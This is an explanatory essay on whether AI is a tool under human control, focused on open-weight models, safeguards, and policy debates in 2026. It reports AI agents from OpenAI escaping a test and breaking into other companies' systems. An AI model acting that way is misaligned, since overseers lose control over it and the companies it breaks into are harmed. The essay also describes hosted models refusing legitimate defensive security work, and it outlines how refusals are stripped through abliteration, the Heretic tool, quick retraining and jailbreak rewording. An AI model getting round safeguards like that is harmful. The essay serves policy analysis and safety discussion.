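# AI as a tool under human control, and the problem of developers and users who leave out safety limits

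## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) models write text and computer code, answer questions, make images and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks on a computer. Many people think of them as tools. On this "tool view", a model does nothing until somebody gives it an instruction, so whoever gives the instruction is in charge and is responsible for what follows. A common reply is to accept most of this view but ask which people are in charge. Some of them will publish or sell capable models without safety limits, and if one developer's model refuses a dangerous request, the person who made it can turn to another developer's model.

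Much of the disagreement that follows depends on a fairly mundane fact, namely whose computer the model runs on.

### Weights, and who holds them

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a model weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, software runs the network on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The result is a very large file of weights. Anyone with the file can run the model and can also train it further, which changes its weights and behaviour.

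The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of research, estimates that training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Once a model is trained, copying its file costs almost nothing.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns general knowledge and skills from a huge amount of data, which produces a base model. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model responds. The model usually learns to decline harmful requests at this stage, after it has gained general abilities.

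A hosted model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, stays on its provider's servers. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, but they never receive the model's weights. The provider can therefore watch what people ask for, limit it, or cut off someone's access. It can also fix a fault for every user at once.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable ones, all of them Chinese. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device. Once the download finishes, the developer has no further part in the matter: it cannot see what people do with the model, and it cannot take the model back. A hosting site can delete its copy, which puts off casual users, but anyone who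 saved the file still has it. (People often call these models "open source". Most are not, strictly, because the developers keep the training data and training code to themselves.)

The two kinds overlap slightly. For example, some providers let customers train a hosted model further without giving them the weights. But in this dispute, the question is nearly always whether the provider still controls the user's access to the model.

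Either kind of model can serve as an agent. An agent is a model that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser or access to files, and takes many steps without a person approving each one. If a user asks about a trip to Lisbon, an ordinary chatbot returns a list of flights, while an agent may compare the fares, fill in the forms and pay. A person supplies the input in both cases, but the agent takes dozens of actions in response to one sentence.

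### Safeguards, and which of them need the provider

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sorts safeguards for open-weight models into those inside the model, those in the software around it, and procedures such as audits and customer checks. This grouping is useful because it roughly predicts which safeguards remain after someone downloads the model.

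| Safeguard | How it works | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The developer leaves out material on, say, biological weapons, so the model learns little about them | Works | Still works, unless someone trains the missing knowledge back in |
| Trained refusals | Post-training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Works, though clever wording sometimes gets past it | Works until someone edits or retrains the weights |
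| Filters | Separate software screens requests and answers | Works | The user can leave it off |
| Monitoring and account bans | The provider looks for signs of misuse and closes accounts | Works, with some misuse going unnoticed | Nothing to monitor and no account to close |
| Identity checks | The provider opens risky abilities only to customers it has vetted | Works as well as the vetting does | No effect once the weights are public |
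| Repair and withdrawal | The provider fixes the model or shuts it down | Reaches every user | Old copies keep running |

The measures in the last three rows work only while the provider runs the model. In practice, the same is true of filters. A developer can publish a filter alongside its weights, and an honest company building a product may welcome it, but the UK AI Security Institute points out that users can trivially disable such add-ons.

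Trained refusals are copied along with a model's weights, so they look like a permanent part of the model. But the institute reports that retraining on a few dozen examples can undo current methods for making refusals permanent within minutes. In research by the institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, filtering the training data was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added after training. This is to be expected, since removing a refusal is easier than teaching a model something it never learned.

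The institute also counts audits and staged release as procedures, and both happen before a model's weights are published. They can inform or delay the decision to publish any model, but they have no effect on a copy that someone has already downloaded.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the dispute comes down to four steps.

1. AI acts on human input.
2. So people control it.
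3. But some people will leave limits out.
4. So a limit set by one developer diverts users to others.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a program that strips trained refusals out of open-weight models, states the first two steps plainly. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report republished by the radio station WYSU, Weidmann compares AI to a search engine and calls its use by criminals "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools".

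Step 2 follows less directly from step 1 than it seems to. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. A person can start a machine without having that ability. This difference hardly matters for a chatbot that gives one answer and waits, but it could matter a good deal for an agent that is forty steps into a task with nobody watching.

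It is also unclear who "people" are in step 2. With a hosted model, the user picks the task and the provider sets the limits, so they share control. With a downloaded model, the user has full control. Someone who removes the refusals from a copy on their own machine has, if anything, more control over AI than any ChatGPT customer.

Step 3 is therefore consistent with step 2. If anything, it follows from step 2, since people who really control their tools will use them differently, and some will use them badly. But step 3 removes the reassurance that many listeners draw from step 2, because a person's control over a model is no evidence that the person is careful.

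Step 4, by contrast, is a prediction that users will move from a developer that sets a limit to one that does not, which is called diversion here. Diversion requires another model that is good enough for the purpose, and users who know about it and find the switch worth the trouble. These conditions may all be met for a professional criminal but not for an angry teenager, so step 4 can be true of some users but not others.

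People who accept step 4 draw opposite conclusions from it.

One argument for dropping the limits is that if they only move users elsewhere, the developer loses customers and nobody is safer. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a similar argument as common: safety controls on open-weight models are pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes, and the people to worry about will use the modified version. NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) expresses a milder form of the same worry, that premature restrictions on open models will "drive innovation overseas". Weidmann reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which doesn't depend on users switching models. He objects that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted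 models, they will stay powerful.

The other conclusion is that diversion is a reason to make the limits bind everyone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, takes this position in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026). He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part. He rejects a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models because, as in step 4, it would miss the people who carry out attacks, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic sells hosted models, and some critics have accused it of wanting to ban open-weight ones to protect that business, which Amodei denies.

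The Tech Policy Press article also calls for government review to cover open-weight models, even though users can remove their safeguards. It cites an example from Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus in a laboratory to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The example shows that the model no longer refused the request, but not whether the answer would have worked or how much it added to what a determined person could already find, which researchers call marginal risk.

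Both camps need step 4 to be at least mostly true. If few users switch, one developer's limit does some good on its own, which weakens the case for dropping it and makes binding everyone else less urgent. If many switch, the choice between the two conclusions depends largely on whether any rule can reach the developers and users who leave limits out.

### Four ways in which limits go missing

"Leaving limits out" in step 3 covers four different events. Three of them produce an unrestricted model, which is a capable model without working safeguards. In the fourth, the safeguards remain but the user gets around the provider's control.

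Some models lack safety limits because nobody added them. A base model that has only been through pre-training has had no safety training, and some developers publish base models for others to build on. A novelist who downloads one to help with a crime story will find that it continues whatever text it is given, including a description of a burglary, even though nobody has tampered with it. A developer can also finish a model and decide not to teach it to refuse.

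More often in the current debate, a user removes the limits after the developer has published the weights. One recent method is "abliteration", which alters the weights so that the model loses its ability to refuse. This used to take a specialist, but a program called Heretic now automates it. WYSU reports that the user types two lines of instructions and may wait only a few minutes. So a student whose laptop model declines questions about drug doses can use Heretic to make a copy that doesn't decline any request. If the student uploads that copy, other people can use it without running Heretic themselves.

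The developer may also switch limits off on purpose, for a test or for a customer. Limits are switched off for tests because a filter hides what the underlying model can do, as OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, explains in an account of outside evaluations of its models. As for customers, a security firm hired to try to break into a bank's systems needs a model that will write attack code. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a programme for such firms, and its figures show that filters and trained refusals are separate safeguards. On a set of requests for advanced attack techniques, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters on. It completed 2.0% with the filters off, because the trained refusals were still in the weights. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

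OpenAI designed that test itself, and the requests come from the riskier end of security work, so the filters may well matter more for ordinary questions. But the jump to 95.0% took further training, which customers of a hosted model could not have done without the provider's help, whereas anyone who holds the weights of an open model can do it alone. OpenAI also loosened the limits on what these customers could ask for while still restricting who could be a customer, and it kept other safeguards, including identity checks, monitoring and legal undertakings.

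Finally, people avoid limits through stolen or resold access. For example, a fraudster whose account has been banned can pay a reseller to pass requests through an account in another name. The model's refusals and the provider's filters still apply, but the ban and the identity check have failed. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on attackers who combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the channel through which other software sends requests to a hosted model.

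Stealing the weights of a leading closed model would be far more serious, because the thief could run the model on their own machines and remove its safety limits, as with any other model they ran themselves. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Jailbreaking is a separate problem, in which a user words a request to get past safeguards that are in place. For example, a user might get a forbidden answer from a hosted model by asking for it as a poem. The provider can still notice, close the account and train the next version to resist the trick.

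## The view that AI is a tool and its users are responsible

Few people have acted on the tool view as directly as Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the German programmer who wrote Heretic. In the NPR report of May 2026, he described AI as a system for processing and retrieving information, which people can put to many uses. Some of those people are criminals. Criminals also use phones and hire cars, and few of us conclude that the phone company took part in the crime. (In early December 2026 the news site NEWSru.co.il reported that Weidmann had died in the Indian city of Bhopal, aged 41.)

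Weidmann also objected to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, which he told NPR "creates a stifling intellectual climate". Someone could share this objection while doubting that AI is a mere tool. He was working to keep Heretic available in case hosting sites took down the models it produces.

The tool view also has a practical argument in its favour, which is that whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch criminals and do security research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism research centre NCITE, said that police may use one to simulate a terrorist attack. A commercial chatbot may well refuse to explain how an attacker might get into a stadium, whether a police trainer or an attacker is asking. If the model can't tell the two apart, the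 tool view is right at least that the difference lies in the person.

### Whether a tool can be neutral

Philosophers call the general claim the value-neutrality thesis. It holds that only the uses of an object are good or bad, not the object itself. The same kitchen knife can slice bread or stab a neighbour. Many people take this for granted, but the philosopher Heyndels notes that explicit defences are hard to find and names one clear exception, Joseph Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). Pitt argues, roughly, that anyone who says a machine contains values should be able to say what fact about the machine they mean and how we could check it. Otherwise, in his view, they are only speaking figuratively about the values of the people who built it.

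The best-known reply, which predates Pitt's chapter, comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. He argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that technical objects can "embody specific forms of power and authority". His famous example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Winner said that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses and the poorer people who relied on them. Later scholars have disputed that story, but another of Winner's examples doesn't depend on bad intent or misuse. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that was expensive and suited large fields, so big farms gained from it and many small growers gave up.

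Winner grants that there is "an obvious wisdom" in looking at the society around a machine, but he objects to looking only there. Pitt can accept that the harvester changed who prospered, as long as nobody credits it with a view about small farms. The two are therefore closer than they seem. Both can accept that a design makes some uses easier than others, which is the point that matters for AI. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* gives the example of guns, which are "much more biased toward killing people than, say, pillows", although people have also killed with pillows.

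A model that never refuses makes it easier to write a scam, so by Winner's standard Heretic's products aren't neutral. The models it starts from aren't neutral either, because their trained refusals are also designed and apply one company's judgement to every conversation, which is more or less what Weidmann was complaining about. Anyone who takes Winner seriously has to defend the refusals on their merits, and can't treat them as the natural state of the model.

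### Guns and search engines

AI is usually compared to a gun, and at first glance the comparison fits open-weight models fairly well. A gun's maker loses control of it once it is sold, the owner chooses the target, and most owners never hurt anyone.

The comparison with guns supports the tool view less well than it first appears to, though some of the differences favour that view. A gun has few uses, whereas a model that can write a threatening letter can also translate a menu or fix a spreadsheet, so restricting models deprives honest people of much more. But a gun adds only force, and its owner still has to work out whom to attack and how to get close, while a model may supply some of the knowledge and the plan. Gun factories also make their products one at a time, with serial numbers, and a shop can check the buyer's licence, whereas anyone can copy a file of model weights for next to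 nothing, and there may be no seller to make such a check.

Santa Clara University's *Time to re-think a bad slogan* accepts that people do the killing but adds that owning a gun can shape their habits and incline them to act in certain ways. A chatbot could do this more directly because it talks and, unlike most ordinary tools, can congratulate its user. Hunter told NPR that some models stripped of their safety limits respond to a plan for a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, and he worried about how this would affect somebody with no other social contact. He was describing demonstrations, so we don't know how often real users encounter this or whether it changes what they do.

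Weidmann preferred to compare AI to a search engine. The comparison works for a factual question whose answer is already on a web page, but less well when the user wants something done with the answer. Someone who searches for advice on telephone fraud gets pages that other people wrote, many of them warnings. A model that never refuses requests can write a script for the call, make the caller sound like a victim's bank, and revise the script if the victim hangs up.

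The comparison is also weak because a search engine is a hosted service. The company that runs it can drop a page from the results, keep a record of searches and obey a court order. In those respects it is much more like ChatGPT than a model with its safety limits removed, running on somebody's laptop with no company in between. A critic of Weidmann could cite search engines as a precedent for limits on a general-purpose source of information. A downloaded encyclopedia would have served his argument better, though an encyclopedia can't revise its text on request.

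### Control through deployment

Another version of the tool view doesn't depend on technology being neutral. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor see AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan stressed that they did not mean comparable to a hammer or a toothbrush.

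Their case rests on the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers find a new method, companies build products with it, and then people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Benefits and harms arrive mainly in this last stage, which is also the slowest, and where the stakes are high a hospital or a regulator can halt adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like this make careful institutions slow to adopt AI, which gives people time to decide how to use it.

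They don't want a person to approve every action. In most settings, they argue, that person will either become a rubber stamp or lose out to a competitor who has dropped the check. They would rather borrow from safety engineering and computer security:

- audits before a system goes into use and at intervals afterwards;
- monitoring that calls in a person when the system behaves unexpectedly;
- circuit breakers that stop the system when it crosses a set threshold;
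- "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what its task requires;
- actions that people can reverse.

An agent that books travel could then have permission to spend up to £400 on one flight, with an hour to cancel and no access to the rest of the customer's bank account. The agent may take fifty steps alone, but a person has decided in advance how much damage those steps can do.

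Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a model's own safeguards can do much to prevent deliberate misuse. A marketer and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive email to a named person. The fraudster's request is harmful because of the rest of the scheme, which the model has no access to. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers that block fake websites, and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would screen purchases of the materials. They accept that training models to refuse harmful requests slows down casual wrongdoers, but they think determined ones will always get round it.

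This account of control is most convincing for organisations that have something to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did better in self-driving cars than Cruise, which lost its licence. A fraudster using a downloaded model has no licence at risk and won't install a circuit breaker. On the essay's view, the only protection left against him is the defences around the victim, so their quality matters a great deal.

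Critics object to the label itself. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong's sister site GreaterWrong, says much of this is wrong.

Its author argues that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. He or she calls the idea that AI is merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor revised part of their case in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during testing. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks that arise before a model goes on sale. This is a substantial correction, since the original essay relied on people exercising control at the deployment stage. They still think control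 can keep pace with AI's abilities if companies invest in it, and they want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capable models to remain widely available, including to people who would misuse them. They call for more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In his July lecture, Narayanan added that the framework holds unless something, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, breaks the pattern of past technologies.

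### Tools that become agents

Much earlier, in May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI that could only advise. He made the proposal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about advanced AI with goals of its own. The discussion post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part.

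Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He said that a tool and an agent differ in one instruction. Both programs begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can choose which second step to include. Karnofsky thought that such a tool would be extremely useful and much safer, because nothing in its instructions would lead it to deceive anyone.

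He knew of the objection that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that they would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security to stop them from launching unsafe agents. So even in 2012, the proposal depended on someone restraining the people who wouldn't follow it.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that ordinary commercial pressure would be enough to produce agents. The argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person's check takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, even infinitely fast software can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast as before. Suppose software takes five minutes to prepare a trade and a person takes five minutes to approve it. Here *h* is one half, so faster software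 can at most double the speed. As the software gets faster, the person accounts for more of the delay. Once the software needs only five seconds, that share is about 98%, and the firm has a strong reason to remove the person.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will be better at learning. A program that can choose what to look at next, or which experiment to run, often learns more from the same effort, much as a medical trial that can stop early may need fewer patients. An agent can also choose just to answer instead of acting, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. Gwern also doubted that tools were very safe. A tool's summary may omit the one drawback that matters, and people who trust it stop checking. Drivers who follow Google Maps already change the traffic it was meant to describe.

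The economic prediction has held up well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to escape human control, note in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to their book, that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. It is less clear whether the argument about learning has held up, since today's models gain most of their general knowledge in pre-training, from text that somebody else collected. Together, these points suggest that a very capable system could work as a tool, as Karnofsky argued, but that people would still go on to build agents, as Gwern predicted.

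Gwern agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI systems that need a person to approve every step will often lose out to competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to develop other forms of oversight, partly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, whereas Gwern expects the pressure for more autonomy to continue. In either case, whether a model advises or acts is now largely a setting that someone chooses.

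### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the free website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (July 2026) that several people make the choices that lead to harm, and that each should answer for the choices they controlled. He supports open weights, and he doesn't think the decision to publish them is the only one that counts.

In a hypothetical case, a fraudster uses an AI email service to rob a bank's customers. The developer of the underlying model controlled its training and testing, and decided to publish the weights. A hosting site decided what to tell people about the model's origin, which security checks to run on the files and who could download them. Another company built the model into an email service for sales teams, and decided whether a new customer could send ten thousand messages without approval and whether to keep a log. The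 fraudster chose the victims and wrote the lie.

Under Buytaert's principle, the fraudster is responsible for the fraud. The product builder may share the blame if it let a day-old account send unlimited messages. The hosting site would be responsible for misleading information about the model, and the developer for careless testing. But the developer wouldn't be responsible merely because a criminal used its model, just as the Drupal project isn't responsible for every fraudulent website that runs on its code.

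Suppose the fraudster instead downloads the model, removes its refusals and uses it to write the program that sends the emails. The product builder and the user are now the same person, and the developer and the hosting site could only have intervened before the download. Under the principle, it is still clear who is to blame, but nearly all of the blame falls on one person, who may be anonymous and in another country, so assigning it may do little for the victims.

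Buytaert recognises the difficulty, and says the strongest argument for restricting a release is that nobody can undo it. His general answer is to regulate each person at the point they control, as governments do with driving. Carmakers must meet safety standards and drivers must pass a test. In many American states, a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. His bar example also shows the difficulty, because a bartender can see the customer, whereas a site that offers weights to anyone usually knows little about who is downloading them or why.

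Buytaert would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than closed models and other available tools already make it. There would also have to be clear evidence that blocking it would reduce the danger, not just move access to another country or website. Fraud doesn't qualify as catastrophic harm, however common it becomes. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached the catastrophic threshold, though he thought one eventually would.

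The same principle can count against a company that wants to blame its model, because a company that runs the model itself is the user. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling OpenAI's agents "rogue". They argue that a model has no intentions of its own and that its outputs are "the result of processes and decisions made by humans", so investigators should start with what OpenAI's managers decided.

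People who hold any of these versions of the tool view have to concede to its critics that, if users control AI, what happens depends on who those users are and what they want. Even people who accept the slogan about guns have to decide who should own one, and background checks are one attempt to do that. Weidmann argued that everybody should have unrestricted AI models, because otherwise only the powerful would. OpenAI gave customers it had vetted access to the cybersecurity model that it had trained to refuse less. Both approaches are consistent with the belief that AI is a tool, and that belief is not a reason to prefer either one.

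## The case for wide access to capable models

Many large companies support a milder version of Weidmann's argument. Both versions start from the fact that some people will always have capable models without safety limits. The companies conclude that everyone else should have strong models too, if only to protect themselves. Some supporters want developers to publish more weights and others want hosted models to refuse less, but few want to abolish safeguards altogether.

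### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, promoted the company's three-page open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Reports had emerged four days earlier that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The signers don't mention China directly. They oppose premature restrictions on open models and ask Washington to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools.

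The signers first argue that open models lower costs and increase competition. A startup or a university can build on a published model without training its own, and can save the expensive leading models for problems that need them. A clinic sorting appointment requests, for example, probably doesn't need the best model. The signers expect competition to spread from model developers to chips, cloud computing and applications, which would cut prices and stop a few companies from taking most of the gains. Dario Amodei, who didn't sign, agreed in his July post for Anthropic that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases".

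The next argument is that downloadable models give customers more control. A company that rents a hosted model depends on the provider's prices, rules and continued service. If it downloads a model instead, it can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model, and keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt. These benefits are real, but they apply to every customer, including a hospital that wants to keep its patients' records in the building and a fraudster who wants to keep his victims' details on his laptop. Whether the hospital's independence justifies giving the fraudster the same independence is a question of values.

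The signers argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. For example, a bank's security staff may want a model to attack a copy of the bank's systems to find weak points before a thief does. This is a good reason to give the bank a capable model, but not yet a reason to publish the weights, since a provider could serve the bank over the internet. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which three days later announced a group that builds open security tools, gives a reason to publish them. It argues that defenders who can't run and adapt a model themselves may be delayed when speed matters most.

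The signers also expect outside scrutiny to make models safer, as it has with open-source software. The comparison fits only partly, because nobody can read a file of weights and point to the faulty line as a programmer can with code. Researchers who have the file can still run experiments that a hosted service wouldn't allow.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay from the main site for sharing models, puts more weight on open code. When a program's code is public, many people can find a flaw, confirm it, coordinate a response and spread the repair. With closed code, one company has to do all four. Secrecy also protects closed programs less than it did, because AI is getting better at working out what a program does without its source code. This is a strong argument for open software, but a hosted model could help repair it too.

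The last argument is that wide access can reduce single points of failure. If most banks and hospitals relied on two or three closed models, one breach or one government order could affect them all. Something like this happened in June 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The British government has since been assessing how losing access to the best American models would affect the country, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* A downloaded model would have kept running, but a popular open-weight model can also be a single point of failure, because a flaw in it is present in every copy and nobody can repair them all.

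The signers admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that a developer loses control of the weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still argue that prohibition is the wrong response and that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms". This is hard to reconcile with their admission, because by the time somebody has demonstrated a harm, the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

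NVIDIA and 24 others signed the first version of the letter, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that none of them sold access to a leading closed model. Later the same day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signers, including OpenAI. A few days later, PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reported 77. By 3 August, more than 270 had joined NVIDIA, including Google and Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to decline.

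A long list of companies is weak evidence that the arguments are right. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that a company's business model helps predict its position. NVIDIA, for instance, benefits from every additional model that needs chips, while Anthropic sells only hosted models. Google and OpenAI fit this pattern less well, since they signed even though they mostly sell closed models, but signing didn't commit them to publishing anything.

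### Saxe on attackers and defenders

The security researcher Joshua Saxe had made the argument about defence in more detail on 1 July, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026).

1. Attackers and defenders can use the same models, one to exploit a flaw and the other to fix it. What matters is who adopts them faster and uses them better.
2. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the providers' security teams will watch them and block them.
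3. They have an alternative. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and an attacker can remove the refusals and train the model further for attacks.
4. Defenders are far more numerous and have far more computing chips. They also control the software under attack and can check it before release.
5. Limits on closed models therefore take little from attackers and a good deal from defenders.

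Nearly all of this is empirical, and some of it is better supported than the rest. Step 3 is roughly right. Hedlin reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. But this delay can also be an argument for holding a model back. If a software company gets a new model in March and uses it to repair a flaw, an attacker who gets an equally good model in July can't use that flaw against machines whose owners have installed the repair. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in April, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, put the delay at 6 to 18 months and called it "a total blessing".

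Step 2 is only partly true, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found attackers buying access to hosted models from illegal resellers. It also depends on providers continuing to monitor their users, because attackers would have much less reason to stay away if monitoring stopped. Saxe recognises this and wants closed models to be widely available "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response", so he objects to refusals and restricted access, not to safeguards in general.

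I think step 4 is the weakest. Defenders as a group may own most of the chips, but a small-town hospital can't borrow them when somebody attacks it. It has to protect every way into its network, while the attacker needs only one. Saxe's partial answer is that skilled teams can already break into any organisation they like, so AI adds little for them, while defenders, who are already losing, have a strong motive to adopt it. That leaves out unskilled attackers, who may gain the most. Many defenders also seem slow to adopt even cheap protections, since Saxe lists neglected precautions such as updating software and requiring more than a password to log in.

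He wrote that there had been no sudden crisis of AI-driven attacks. By November the National Cyber Security Centre was reporting a marked rise.

He argues separately for open weights. He accepts that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers more capability "in the shadows", where no provider can watch them. But he asks readers to imagine that 80% of AI use in liberal democracies runs on models under the Chinese government's indirect control, and that those models are executing commands on everyone's servers. He considers this by far the greater danger. The 80% figure is hypothetical, and he offers no evidence that any Chinese model contains a trap. He also doubts that anyone could stop capable models from spreading, because that would require a degree of cooperation that the United States and China have failed to reach on Taiwan, Iran and climate change.

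### Delangue and Sacks

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, puts more emphasis on whether defenders need a provider's permission. In July an AI agent broke into his company's systems. Hosted models refused to analyse the attack, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. "Attackers are already using agents, and they obviously don't respect any guardrails," he told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. He argued that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, that open models are the fastest way to provide them, and that a security team in the middle of an attack can't stop to ask a provider to unlock its account.

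His company, Hugging Face, drew a more cautious lesson. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends that defenders have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A company can follow that advice while hosted models such as ChatGPT and Claude keep their limits.

Axios reports that the attacker turned out to be a set of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a test. So the incident is a poor example of criminals using unrestricted open-weight models, but it supports NVIDIA's point that closed models can be dangerous too.

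David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, used the same incident to argue about trade. He wrote on 19 July that there was no reason for American models to have limits on "tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", and that such limits only made the country less competitive. He also said that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) notes that this figure is one developer's claim.

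Sacks is probably right that a refusal can lose a sale. If an engineer asks for help with a bug and the model declines, the engineer may well try a Chinese model next. But his conclusion also depends on the limits doing no good, which would be true only if the people they are meant to stop switched models as readily as the engineer. Under his rule, American companies would also have to drop each limit as soon as a Chinese developer published a model that could do the restricted task, so the least cautious developer would in effect set the limits for everyone. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much risk people should accept in return for a commercial lead, which is a question of values.

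### Whether wide access favours defenders

In his reply to the letter, Amodei rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The signers had been slightly more careful than these claims suggest, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

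Amodei's example in the Anthropic post is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using easily obtained materials. Defenders would then need to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. Amodei expects this to take years even if it goes well, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Giving both sides the same model wouldn't make the contest equal, because the defenders are slowed by trials and manufacturing as well as by a lack of knowledge.

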